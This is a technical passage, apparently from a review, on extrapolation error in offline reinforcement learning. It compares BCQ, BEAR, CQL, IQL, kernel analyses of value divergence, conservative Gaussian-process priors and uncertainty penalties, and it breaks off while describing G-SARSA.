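Fujimoto and colleagues built batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to keep the agent near its data. A generative model proposes ten actions like those recorded in similar states, a second network adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting agent in all three regimes. Increasing $\Phi$ in the imitation regime lowered returns and made the value estimates less stable. This is good evidence that distance from the recorded actions caused the failure.

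Extrapolation error also occurs when an agent chooses from a short list of actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single policy per game. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, while a version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed them.

### Better data can make learning harder

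In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) studied how errors at untried actions enter the Bellman targets. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another popular algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The trained agent's actual returns were negative, while its predicted values were huge and positive. More expert data did not fix the problem, so it was not ordinary overfitting.

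They then compared algorithms on a million transitions each from a random policy, a mediocre one and a near-optimal one. TD3, an improved version of DDPG, often did well on the random data, where no action is out of distribution because the policy takes every action equally often. It failed on the near-optimal data. BCQ did well on the near-optimal data but poorly on the random data, where staying close to the recorded behaviour means acting almost at random.

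Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, restricts the agent to actions that the data-collecting policy takes with some minimum probability. The agent doesn't have to match how often the policy takes them. If an operator chose the best action 5% of the time, BEAR can choose it every time. BEAR learned well from all three kinds of data, although performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

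Maximisation bias could explain some of these overestimates even without missing data. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with Double DQN, which reduces the bias by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. On Atari data, Double DQN still predicted far higher returns than it achieved, and the gap grew as the researchers removed data. They conclude that extrapolation is the main source of the error. Some of the error could still come from maximisation bias, which Double DQN reduces but does not eliminate.

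Another learner used the recorded next action in its targets, as SARSA does, and chose greedily only after training. It overestimated far less. Its median score was similar to Double DQN's with the full datasets and considerably better with small subsets. The final greedy choice can still pick a bad action whose value is overestimated, but that overestimate never enters the training targets.

In another experiment, they replaced a quarter of an expert's decisions in a three-dimensional maze game with random actions. Agents trained to imitate the data did worse, but the reinforcement learners' returns stayed the same or improved, because the random actions gave them evidence about choices the expert avoided.

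### The size of the failure

D4RL is a standard collection of fixed datasets for testing offline learners. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, and scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Valdettaro and colleagues compile results from earlier work on 15 datasets, and the table averages these results over the three robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" data include everything collected while training such an agent, and "medium-expert" data come from a mixture of medium and expert policies.

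| Data | Unmodified SAC | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.5 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Medium-replay | 2.6 | 24.8 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Medium | 18.6 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Medium-expert | 10.3 | 62.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| Expert | 0.2 | 102.1 | 100.4 | 104.8 |
| All 15 datasets | 9.0 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |

SAC beat imitation only on the random data. With expert data it did no better than a random policy, while imitation, which copies the recorded actions, matched the expert. SAC's score of 18.6 on medium data comes almost entirely from HalfCheetah, where results varied widely between runs. SAC scored only 2.6 on the medium-replay data, even though they include the mistakes of an agent in training, which suggests that varied data alone is not enough. DDPG failed in much the same way in the final-buffer regime.

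### Two ways to avoid the error

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of recorded ones. An overestimated action attracts the policy, which strengthens the downward pressure on its value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the estimated value of the policy is then a lower bound on its true value. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the one that collected the data, the penalty at a state is proportional to

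$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s))^2}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

For a policy that always takes one action, this sum is 1 if the action makes up half of the data at that state and 99 if it makes up 1%. CQL therefore also penalises good actions that are rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's scores on mixtures of random and expert data fell as the random share grew.

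Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an untried action during training. In place of the maximum, it uses an expectile of the values of recorded actions, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines as the number $m$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(x<m)|\,(x-m)^2\right]$$

The expectile is the mean at $\tau = 0.5$, and larger settings give more weight to high values. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the expectile is 5 at $\tau = 0.5$, 7 at 0.7 and 9 at 0.9. An untried action has no effect, even if the network would assign it a value of 1,000. The learner uses the expectile at the next state in its Bellman target, then trains a policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with above-average values. Rare good actions are again a problem. If only 5% of the actions are worth 10 and the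 rest are worth 0, the expectile at $\tau = 0.7$ is 1.1, and raising it to 8.4 requires a $\tau$ of 0.99. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which presents a newer offline method, gives 0.7 as the typical setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that an offline learner can improve without explicitly maximising over unsupported actions.

### A kernel explanation of divergence

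Missing data explain why a network's estimates are wrong, but not why they grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain the growth with a kernel, which makes their results directly comparable with GPs. For a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$, the neural tangent kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

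It describes how much a small training step at $x$ changes the prediction at $x'$. Suppose the learner has one transition, from pair $x$ to a next pair $x'$, and the target is above the current estimate. Training raises the estimate at $x$, but it also raises the estimate at $x'$, and with it the target. If

$$\gamma\, k(x',x) > k(x,x)$$

the target rises faster than the estimate, so the gap between them widens with every step. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

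For a whole dataset, let $X$ be the stored pairs and $X'$ the next pairs, with the greedy action in each. Once the network's kernel and greedy actions have settled, training diverges if the matrix

$$A = \gamma\,K(X',X) - K(X,X)$$

has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This test matched the outcome in their experiments. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step. The theory leaves out some common stabilising devices, such as a slowly updated copy of the network for computing targets.

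A standard network easily satisfies the condition because its kernel can grow with distance. In a two-layer network, a training step at the input (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the prediction at the training point. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising the estimate at the training point by 1 would therefore raise a target based on the distant point by about 4. The greedy actions also drifted to the edge of the permitted range, where this effect is strongest.

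Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, makes the kernel peak at the training point and fade with distance. Yue and colleagues tested it on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where expert-level scores would total about 900. With only 1% of the transitions, all the existing algorithms they tested diverged, including CQL. Adding layer normalisation raised the total score from 50 to 300 for CQL, and from 70 to 228 for TD3 with an imitation penalty. With all the data, it made little difference.

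These results suggest that a learner may not need to stay close to recorded actions to keep its values stable. On a maze task, an algorithm with a weak imitation penalty improved and then diverged, while a strong penalty kept it from ever leaving the maze. With layer normalisation, the weak penalty was enough. But stable values can still be wrong, and even the improved scores on 1% of the data were far below expert level.

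### Evidence that other problems matter too

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that value estimates are often not what limits an offline agent. They compared ways of learning values and ways of deriving a policy from them, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. On one walking task, the choice of policy method affected the score much more than the choice of value method. A policy trained to copy good recorded actions scored 99 with IQL's values and 94 with SARSA's. A policy trained to maximise the value estimate, with a penalty for departing from the data, scored 191 and 193.

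The value method mattered more in a large maze with rare rewards. Agents using SARSA's values scored 0 with every policy method, while those using IQL's scored between 12 and 24. Finding a route in this maze requires combining pieces of many unsuccessful trips, so the value of the policy that produced those trips is a poor guide.

Park and colleagues then let IQL agents continue learning online and compared their actions with those of an expert. In many tasks, the agents' accuracy improved in the states they visited themselves but barely changed in the recorded states. This suggests that the agents had already learned what they could about familiar states from offline training, and that their remaining mistakes were in unfamiliar ones.

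These findings do not contradict the earlier experiments. All of Park and colleagues' value methods avoid untried actions during training, so the study provides little evidence about what limits a learner that doesn't avoid them. The remaining weakness is also a kind of extrapolation, to new states instead of new actions.

The experiments also showed that some extrapolation is useful. The better policy method can move slightly beyond the recorded actions when the value estimate rises in that direction. Nudging the agent's actions towards higher estimated values after training also improved results on many tasks. The estimates just past the data were evidently useful, even though estimates farther away can be disastrous.

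Agents can also behave well when their value estimates are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents with rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true ones. On many benchmark datasets, the agents still learned safe policies that performed well. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism about unfamiliar situations, which gives the agent a reason to stay where it has data. If the data mostly show a robot walking and stop when it falls, the agent has to keep walking to stay within the data.

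The D4RL scores do not show whether CQL or IQL estimates values accurately. To check this, researchers have to compare predicted values with actual returns, as Gulcehre and colleagues did.

### What carries over to Gaussian processes

Untried actions can mislead other learners too, because the problem comes from maximising over estimates that the data cannot correct. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrate this with an older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, in an environment with two states and two actions. In state 0, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action 0 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The data contain only these two transitions, which come from the best possible behaviour.

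With a discount factor of 0.9, the method correctly values the two recorded actions at 5.26 and 4.74. But it estimates an action's value by averaging over records of that action, and it has only one record of each. It therefore also predicts 5.26 for action 1 in state 1, so the agent takes that action and stops earning rewards.

A GP can make the same mistake. Suppose it has a prior mean of 0, treats different actions as uncorrelated and fits the two values without noise. If the correlation between the states is $\rho$, the GP predicts $5.26\rho$ for the untried action in state 1. This exceeds 4.74 when $\rho$ is above 0.9. With a squared-exponential kernel, that happens when the states are less than 0.46 length-scales apart. If the learner also uses that prediction in its targets, the estimate for the recorded action in state 0 rises from 5.26 to 6.90 at $\rho = 0.95$.

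In more distant states, the GP agent chooses correctly, but only because its prior mean of zero is low compared with these rewards. If every reward were 1 lower, the agent would prefer the untried action at any distance.

A single GP fit with a decaying kernel does not show the runaway growth that a neural network shows far from its data, because the GP's prediction returns to the prior mean. A squared-exponential kernel also satisfies $k(x',x) \le k(x,x)$, so one transition cannot cause self-excitation. A linear kernel can violate this inequality. With the kernel $1 + xx'$, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a transition from 1 to 2, $\gamma k(x',x)$ is 2.7 and $k(x,x)$ is 2, so the values diverge.

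A GP with a decaying kernel can still diverge when the learner refits it repeatedly on multiple transitions. In the earlier example with transitions from 0 to −0.4 and from 1 to 1.4, the largest eigenvalue of Yue and colleagues' matrix is about 0.10. Their test therefore predicts the same divergence as the explicit calculation, with no neural network involved.

Adding CQL's penalty to a GP's log posterior leaves the posterior Gaussian, because the penalty is linear in the values. A penalty of weight $c$ on the value of one state-action pair lowers the predicted mean there by $c$ times the posterior variance, so the most uncertain estimates are lowered most. IQL's expectile loss does not correspond to Gaussian noise, so a GP that used it would no longer have exact formulas for its mean and variance.

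Fujimoto and colleagues used ensembles of four and ten networks to estimate uncertainty in the imitation regime, and trained the agent to choose actions on which the networks agreed. This stabilised the values, but the agent still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. Unlike a single network, a GP also provides an uncertainty estimate. It bases this estimate on similarity to stored pairs rather than disagreement between networks, so it might do better or worse than the ensembles.

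There is little direct evidence on GPs. The three-regime experiment would be hard to repeat with an exact GP, because the kernel matrix for a million transitions would take about 8 terabytes. The results of Bloor and colleagues are for online agents, but Valdettaro and colleagues did train a GP offline, on four expert trajectories from the mountain-car task. Its policy reached the goal from all 15 starting points they plotted, while TD3 trained on the same data did not. But they deliberately gave the GP a low prior mean and inferred all the values jointly, so the comparison does not show how an ordinary GP Q-learner would have performed.

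## Conservative priors and uncertainty penalties

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot test its estimates, so it needs some reason to stay near its data. One approach is to lower the GP's prior mean, so that predicted values fall where data are missing. Another is to leave the GP unchanged and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each predicted value before choosing an action.

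The table shows both methods applied to the earlier example, in which the agent has tried only action 0 and found it to be worth −10. The prior standard deviation is 10.

| Score used to choose | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, prior mean 0 | −9.9 | −6.0 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Posterior mean, prior mean −20 | −10.1 | −14.0 | −18.7 | −19.9 |
| Posterior mean minus 2 standard deviations, prior mean 0 | −11.9 | −22.0 | −21.2 | −20.1 |

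Without a safeguard the agent takes action 3, and with either safeguard it repeats action 0. Far from the data, the two safeguards give nearly the same values, because subtracting two prior standard deviations from a prior mean of 0 also gives −20. Closer to the data they differ, and the penalty makes action 1 the worst choice because the bad result at action 0 lowers its predicted value while its standard deviation is still 8.0.

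### Which pairs the data support

Offline methods usually try to keep the agent within the distribution of the data. Valdettaro and colleagues instead want it to stay with supported state-action pairs. In a deterministic environment, the procedure for finding them starts from a recorded pair, goes to the state it led to, takes the action the policy would choose there, and continues as long as the next pair is also in the data. If the path ends in a terminal state or returns to a pair it has already passed, the data determine every future reward and the starting pair is supported. If the path reaches an unrecorded pair, the rest of the return is unknown.

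Valdettaro and colleagues tested their GP agent in a small maze. The dataset contains steps in all four directions from each of 100 positions, but some of these steps lead to places from which the dataset records no further steps. A learner that accepts any recorded action would accept these steps too, because they are as common in the data as the others. The GP agent avoided them and reached the goal.

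An agent need not avoid an unfamiliar state if it can be confident of collecting enough reward before it gets there.

### What a conservative prior guarantees

Valdettaro and colleagues call a prior conservative with respect to a policy $\pi$ if its mean is below the true value of every action at every state the policy visits:

$$\mu_Q(s,a) < Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Since the policy changes during training, the learner really needs a prior that is conservative for every policy it might consider.

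Their Theorem 1 states that, for any dataset and policy, if the prior mean is low enough and the prior variance is large enough, every supported pair has a higher posterior mean than every unsupported one. By Corollary 2, with a large enough prior variance, the posterior mean of each supported pair is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of its true value. A greedy agent therefore takes a supported action wherever one exists. It takes the best supported action if that action beats the others by more than $2\varepsilon$.

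The proof requires finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and rewards, and independent priors for different state-action pairs. Independent priors rule out generalisation between pairs, which is the reason for using a GP. The theorem therefore motivates the continuous method but does not cover it.

The formulas in the proof also imply that the estimate for every unsupported pair is too low if the prior mean is below every true value and the noise is negligible, though the theorem does not state this. In the earlier joint-model example, an action earns 10 and leads to an unrecorded pair, and its posterior mean is about 5.5. If no reward can be negative, the action is worth at least 10, and a prior mean just below 0 is conservative. That prior mean also gives an estimate of about 5.5.

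If the only supported alternative is worth 3, the agent correctly takes the unsupported action. Satisfying Theorem 1 here would require a prior mean below −2.7, and the agent would then take the supported action instead. The theorem guarantees that the agent chooses a supported action, which is not always the most valuable one.

### Choosing the prior mean

The true values aren't known in advance, so Valdettaro and colleagues propose shifting the rewards by subtracting the smallest recorded reward, $r_{\min}$, from every reward. No reward in the data is then negative, so any prior mean below 0 is conservative for every policy. In practice they set the prior mean to exactly 0. Without the shift, the same effect would require a prior mean below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 for a smallest reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

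The argument holds only if the dataset contains the worst reward the environment can give. Data from a careful operator may include no falls down the stairs. If so, the true value of falling is below zero even after the shift, and the prior is too optimistic about an outcome the agent needs to avoid.

In tasks that end, the value of the final state has to be shifted too. If a car gets −1 per step until it reaches its goal, the shift turns every recorded reward into 0. If the learner also fixes the goal's value at 0, as is usual, fast and slow policies both have a value of 0. To keep them distinct, the goal's value would have to be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is what a reward of 0 per step forever is worth after the shift.

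A prior set to the value of a simple controller may not be strictly conservative, but Valdettaro and colleagues expect it to work if it reflects how well a policy would do without relevant data. A prior that is far too low can hurt performance.

### From the posterior to a policy

The GP version uses the joint model, which treats each reward as a noisy measurement of $Q(x_i) - \gamma_i Q(x'_i)$. Here $x'_i$ combines the next state with the action that the current policy would take there, and $\gamma_i$ is 0 if the transition ends the episode. With a constant prior mean $\mu_Q$, the posterior mean is

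$$\hat Q(x) = \mu_Q + c(x)^\top (K_R + \sigma_r^2 I)^{-1}(r - m_R)$$

The $i$-th entry of $m_R$ is the prior mean of the $i$-th reward, $(1-\gamma_i)\mu_Q$. The vector $c(x)$ has entries $k(x,x_i) - \gamma_i k(x,x'_i)$, and $K_R$ holds the corresponding covariances between rewards.

A low prior mean therefore changes how a reward affects the value estimates. With $\mu_Q$ at −100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the prior predicts a reward of −10 for every step that does not end the episode. A reward of 0 is better than that, but if the next state-action pair is unrecorded, the estimate for the current one rises only to about −94.5, so the estimated value of the corridor that leads to an unexplored staircase stays low.

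The policy is a small neural network. In each round, the learner computes the posterior for the current policy, averages $\hat Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the recorded states, and updates the network by gradient ascent to raise that average. Gradient ascent works because the formula is differentiable in the policy's actions. The learner does not use the posterior variance to choose actions.

This procedure produced the mountain-car agent that outperformed TD3. Valdettaro and colleagues gave the car a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, so a zero prior mean needed no shift. After 500 gradient steps, the agent succeeded from all 15 test positions. TD3 trained for 50,000 steps with no offline safeguard, and its losses diverged.

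The state length-scales were chosen by looking at plots of the data and making small adjustments after a first run. The exact choice did not matter much, since multiplying the length-scales by anything from 0.25 to 5 left performance unchanged. With a multiplier of 0.2 the agent succeeded from 11 positions, and with a multiplier of 6 it succeeded from 13. This is encouraging, but a bad length-scale is easy to see here because the state has only two dimensions. Naive TD3 is also a weak baseline, as it fails on most expert data.

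A low prior mean can also reduce overshoot at the edge of the data. In the earlier example, with values of 0 and 10 at inputs 0 and 1, a prior mean of 0 put the highest prediction at input 1.4. A prior mean of −20 moves it to about 0.94, between the two records, where the predicted value is 10.05. If the length-scale is 2, a prior mean of −20 still leaves the highest prediction, 12.1, past the data. Only a prior mean below about −75 would prevent this.

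The maze revealed another weakness of smooth kernels. A downward step from just right of a boundary lands on the goal and earns 1, while the same step from just left of it misses the goal and earns 0. The kernel gives the two steps similar values. To make the second step's high value consistent with its reward of 0, the model assigns a high value to the place where that step lands, although nothing in the data supports this.

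### The neural version and the problem with zero targets

For larger datasets, Valdettaro and colleagues replace the GP with a neural network trained on

$$L = L_{\text{Bellman}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat Q(s,a) - \mu_Q)^2\right]$$

The first term fits the recorded transitions. The second pulls the values of actions sampled from the current policy towards the prior mean, and $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the prior variance. These actions are sampled only at recorded states, so the second term does not directly constrain values at unfamiliar states.

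Adding this to SAC gave an average score of 76.9 on the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets. Comparable methods averaged between 67.3 (conservative Q-learning) and 68.9 (implicit Q-learning). But Valdettaro and colleagues picked the settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which a real offline learner cannot do. The chosen $\alpha$ ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. The baseline scores came from an earlier publication, so some of the eight-point lead may be due to tuning. Valdettaro and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest $\alpha$ at which training stays stable, which doesn't require running policies in the environment, but they have only preliminary evidence for this rule.

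*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier test of almost the same idea. It shows that for linear models, adding untried actions to the data with a label of zero is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. With deep networks, this method made the values far too pessimistic and hurt performance, because the networks were smooth and the zero labels also pulled the values of recorded actions towards zero.

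The two results probably differ because of the weight on the extra term. Bai and colleagues weight errors on untried actions as heavily as errors on recorded ones, whereas Valdettaro and colleagues give errors on untried actions at most a tenth of the weight, and usually much less. Their own tests on HalfCheetah are consistent with this explanation. The score fell gradually as the weight increased, and training became unstable when the weight was too low.

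A GP with low-noise data does not have the same problem, because the prior has little influence where the data are informative. In the opening table, lowering the prior mean by 20 changes the prediction at action 0 by only 0.2.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The second safeguard scores each action by a lower confidence bound:

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

In the four-action example, the multiplier $\kappa$ has to exceed about 1.1 before the agent prefers action 0. This threshold depends on how far the recorded value lies below the prior mean, relative to the prior standard deviation. If action 0 were worth −50 and nothing else changed, it would score −51.5 at a multiplier of 2, while action 3 would score −20.5, so the agent would again take the action it knows least about. Preventing this would require a multiplier of about 5.4.

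Refitting the signal variance helps. A single label of −50 raises the prior standard deviation to about 50, which lowers the bound for action 3 to about −100. A fixed prior mean of −20 does not adjust to the labels. But if all the labels equal the prior mean, refitting removes the predicted uncertainty and therefore the penalty.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, reject such penalties for neural networks because the results depend heavily on the multiplier and on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. They instead use a training penalty that lowers the values of unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

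Bai and colleagues got an uncertainty penalty to work with ten networks, using the disagreement among them as the standard deviation. Penalising the next value in each Bellman target was not enough, so they also had to train each network on untried actions, with its current estimate minus a penalty as the label. The multiplier on the penalty for untried actions starts at 5 and decays to 0.2 because the early uncertainty estimates are poor. The average D4RL score was 74.4, or 76.7 with an addition that makes the networks more diverse. The higher score is almost the same as the 76.9 from the conservative prior, and they used the same settings for all 15 datasets.

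### Why pessimism works in theory

A greedy agent tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this bias a "spurious correlation", because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and has 100 trials in the dataset, while 99 others are worth 0 and have one trial each. The noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 single results averages about 2.5, so a greedy agent almost always picks a worthless action. If the agent subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, the best action scores about 0.7, and any other action needs a result of about 3.7 to beat it. The agent then picks a worthless action about 1% of the time.

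For tasks with several steps, let $\iota_h$ be the exact Bellman backup at step $h$ minus the estimate. The loss of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\text{loss} \le -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]$$

The first sum is the spurious correlation. Now suppose a penalty $\Gamma_h$ is, with high probability, at least as large as the error of the unpenalised backup at every pair. Jin and colleagues subtract it at each step, working backwards from the last. The penalised estimate is then never too high, so $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$ and the first sum can only help. What remains is

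$$\text{loss} \le 2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The expectation is over the pairs that the optimal policy visits, so poorly covered bad actions no longer matter, and the dataset needs to cover only one good way of doing the task. For linear models, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

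In the linear case their penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(x) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(x)}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features and $\Lambda_h$ summarises the features in the data. Bai and colleagues show that the square root is the posterior standard deviation of Bayesian linear regression with a noise variance of 1. A GP replaces the finite list of features with a kernel, so the lower bound in the four-action example is the kernel form of the same penalty.

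Several works extend the theory to kernels, and Jin and colleagues treat a kernel setting themselves. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) applies pessimism to GP models of the dynamics and gives a guarantee that does not need the data to cover every policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a tighter confidence interval for kernel regression, which it describes as applicable to offline learning. The basic interval holds at one fixed state-action pair. Covering $N$ pairs at once requires dividing the allowed failure probability by $N$, which widens the interval.

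The multipliers in these theorems are much larger than those practitioners use. In the linear theorem of Jin and colleagues, $\beta$ is at least proportional to the number of features times the number of steps. With 10 features, 100 steps and a proportionality constant of 1, it exceeds 1,000, even though no value can exceed 100. A penalty with a multiplier of 2 or 3 therefore has the same form as the penalty in the theorems but lacks their guarantee.

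A penalty can also be larger than necessary because it ignores how random the outcomes are. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two penalties for tasks with finitely many state-action pairs. The cruder penalty scales as $H/\sqrt n$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task and $n$ is the number of visits to the pair. The other replaces $H$ with the standard deviation of the reward plus the next value. With 100 steps, 100 visits and a standard deviation of 5, the first penalty is about 10 and the second is about 0.5. A GP that estimates the noise separately at each pair can make a similar adjustment.

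### The mean or a lower bound

Valdettaro and colleagues argue that an agent should maximise the posterior mean, because it is the expected payoff given everything the agent knows. Suppose one action is certainly worth 5 and another has a posterior mean of 8 with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that ranks actions by a lower bound, the mean minus two standard deviations, scores the second at 4 and picks the first. If the posterior is right, that choice yields 3 less on average. On this view, caution belongs in the prior, as a belief about what happens where there is no data.

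The same drawback affects good actions that were rarely tried. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the prior standard deviation is 10, and one action earned 10 in its only trial while another averaged 9 over 100 trials. The second action has the higher lower bound (8.8 versus 7.9), but the first has the higher posterior mean even when the prior mean is −20 (9.7 versus 9.0).

Researchers who build Bayesian learners disagree about whether the learners should be pessimistic. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) requires the expected return under the agent's beliefs to be a lower bound on the true return, and gives more weight to models that predict low values. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids pessimism on the grounds that it limits adaptation and may harm generalisation.

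*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case against uncertainty penalties with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever. The paper's Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then commits to the better one. If it spends the first 10 of 100 plays on the second machine, it gets on average 4 fewer payouts than the penalized agent when that machine pays out 10% of the time, and 40 more when it pays out 90% of the time.

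That advantage depends on the agent being able to learn after deployment. The policies of Valdettaro and colleagues react only to the current state, so they cannot learn from an unsuccessful first play and would repeat the mistake 100 times.

Removing the penalty also brought back overestimation. Ni and colleagues control it by simulating long trajectories with a learned model, so that the target consists mostly of predicted rewards and depends little on a value estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a trajectory has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. The method still uses uncertainty, but to decide where to stop a simulation. Across 33 datasets, it was competitive with leading conservative algorithms, and it set new best scores on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

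Neither approach is safe if the kernel is badly wrong. In the braking example, suppose the recorded value on a dry road at 20 °C is 10, the prior standard deviation is 10, and noise is negligible. The table gives the score for braking on ice at −5 °C.

| Temperature length-scale | Posterior mean, prior mean −20 | Lower bound, prior mean 0, multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | −18.7 | −19.5 |
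| 200 degrees | 9.8 | 7.4 |

With the long length-scale, both scores are close to the dry-road value because the model treats the icy road as if it were already in the data. Combining a low prior mean with a penalty would not help much, because both depend on the same kernel.

A low prior mean and an uncertainty penalty are vulnerable to different errors. If the prior mean is too high, a mean-maximising agent chooses untried actions however large their standard deviation, though a large enough penalty would prevent this. If the approximation loses variance away from the data, the penalty vanishes there, but a low prior mean still works. A designer who trusts the variance estimates less than their knowledge of the reward scale therefore has reason to prefer the low prior mean.

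### A penalty inside model predictive control

GP-RL-MPC, the method of Li and Lee, applies an uncertainty penalty to a controller that plans ahead. Model predictive control simulates a few steps with a model of the plant, finds the inputs with the lowest total cost, applies the first one and then plans again. A short horizon keeps this fast but ignores later costs. Li and Lee look only three steps ahead and add a GP's estimate of the remaining cost:

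$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The controller minimises cost, so a positive $\kappa$ penalises uncertainty. The prior mean is a quadratic function of the distance between the output and its target, so the predicted cost still depends on that distance far from the data.

The GP's inputs describe the state the model predicts before any random disturbance, and its labels come from the costs observed after the disturbances. The predicted cost therefore already averages over disturbances, so the planner can ignore them. The first GP learns directly from the observed costs. Labels for later GPs are 10% new observation and 90% the previous GP's prediction, which prevents abrupt changes in the controller.

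In each round, Li and Lee simulate five runs of 1,000 steps with the current controller, refit the GP and test the resulting controller. They accept it only if its average tracking error has not increased. They tested the method on a simulated reactor that has to keep a product's concentration at a changing target. With $\kappa$ at 3, the sum of squared errors was 77% to 86% lower than for the same controller without a terminal cost, and 80.5% lower on average over five random seeds. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole learned cost, including the GP's mean.

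To isolate the penalty's effect, they compared $\kappa$ values of 3, 0 and −3. For each run, they divided the last error before the first increase by the baseline's error. The averages were 0.19, 0.54 and 0.71. The penalty made improvement steadier, but this measure excludes what happened after the first setback. Li and Lee screened new controllers only when $\kappa$ was 3, and let the other runs continue. In one of those other runs, the controller that used the mean alone recovered from several setbacks and reached an error of 0.39, compared with 0.47 with the penalty. An engineer who can tolerate the setbacks and keep the best controller may therefore gain less from the penalty than the averages suggest.

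The GP's standard deviation also covers only errors in predicting the simulated costs. If the real reactor behaves differently from the simulator, more simulated runs will make the GP more certain and shrink the penalty without making the GP more accurate about the real reactor.

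## Testing for similar memories and falling back on random actions

Low priors and uncertainty penalties change an agent's value estimates. Another safeguard is to stop using those estimates where the agent has no relevant experience. The agent searches its memory for a situation like the present one and repeats the remembered action if it finds a match, or takes a random action if it doesn't. Chiu and Huber use this rule in G-SARSA, but their simpler agent, RF-SARSA, acts on the GP's predictions everywhere.

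### Labels from a table

RF-SARSA estimates values in two layers, and G-SARSA reuses the design. The lower layer is an ordinary SARSA learner, which divides the state space into cells and keeps a table of values, one for each pair of cell and action. After every step, it updates one entry and passes the new value to the upper layer, a GP, as a label. This label becomes the fitness value of a new experience particle, which also contains the agent's exact position and the exact length and direction of its move (the action parameters).

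The labels are less precise than the positions. Two moves north from opposite sides of a cell take their labels from the same table entry, even if only one runs into a wall. Early labels can also be far from the true values. If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, a first step with a reward of −1 gets a label of −0.1, even if it lies on the best route to a reward of 100. Later visits improve the table entry, but the particle keeps its label until another particle replaces it.

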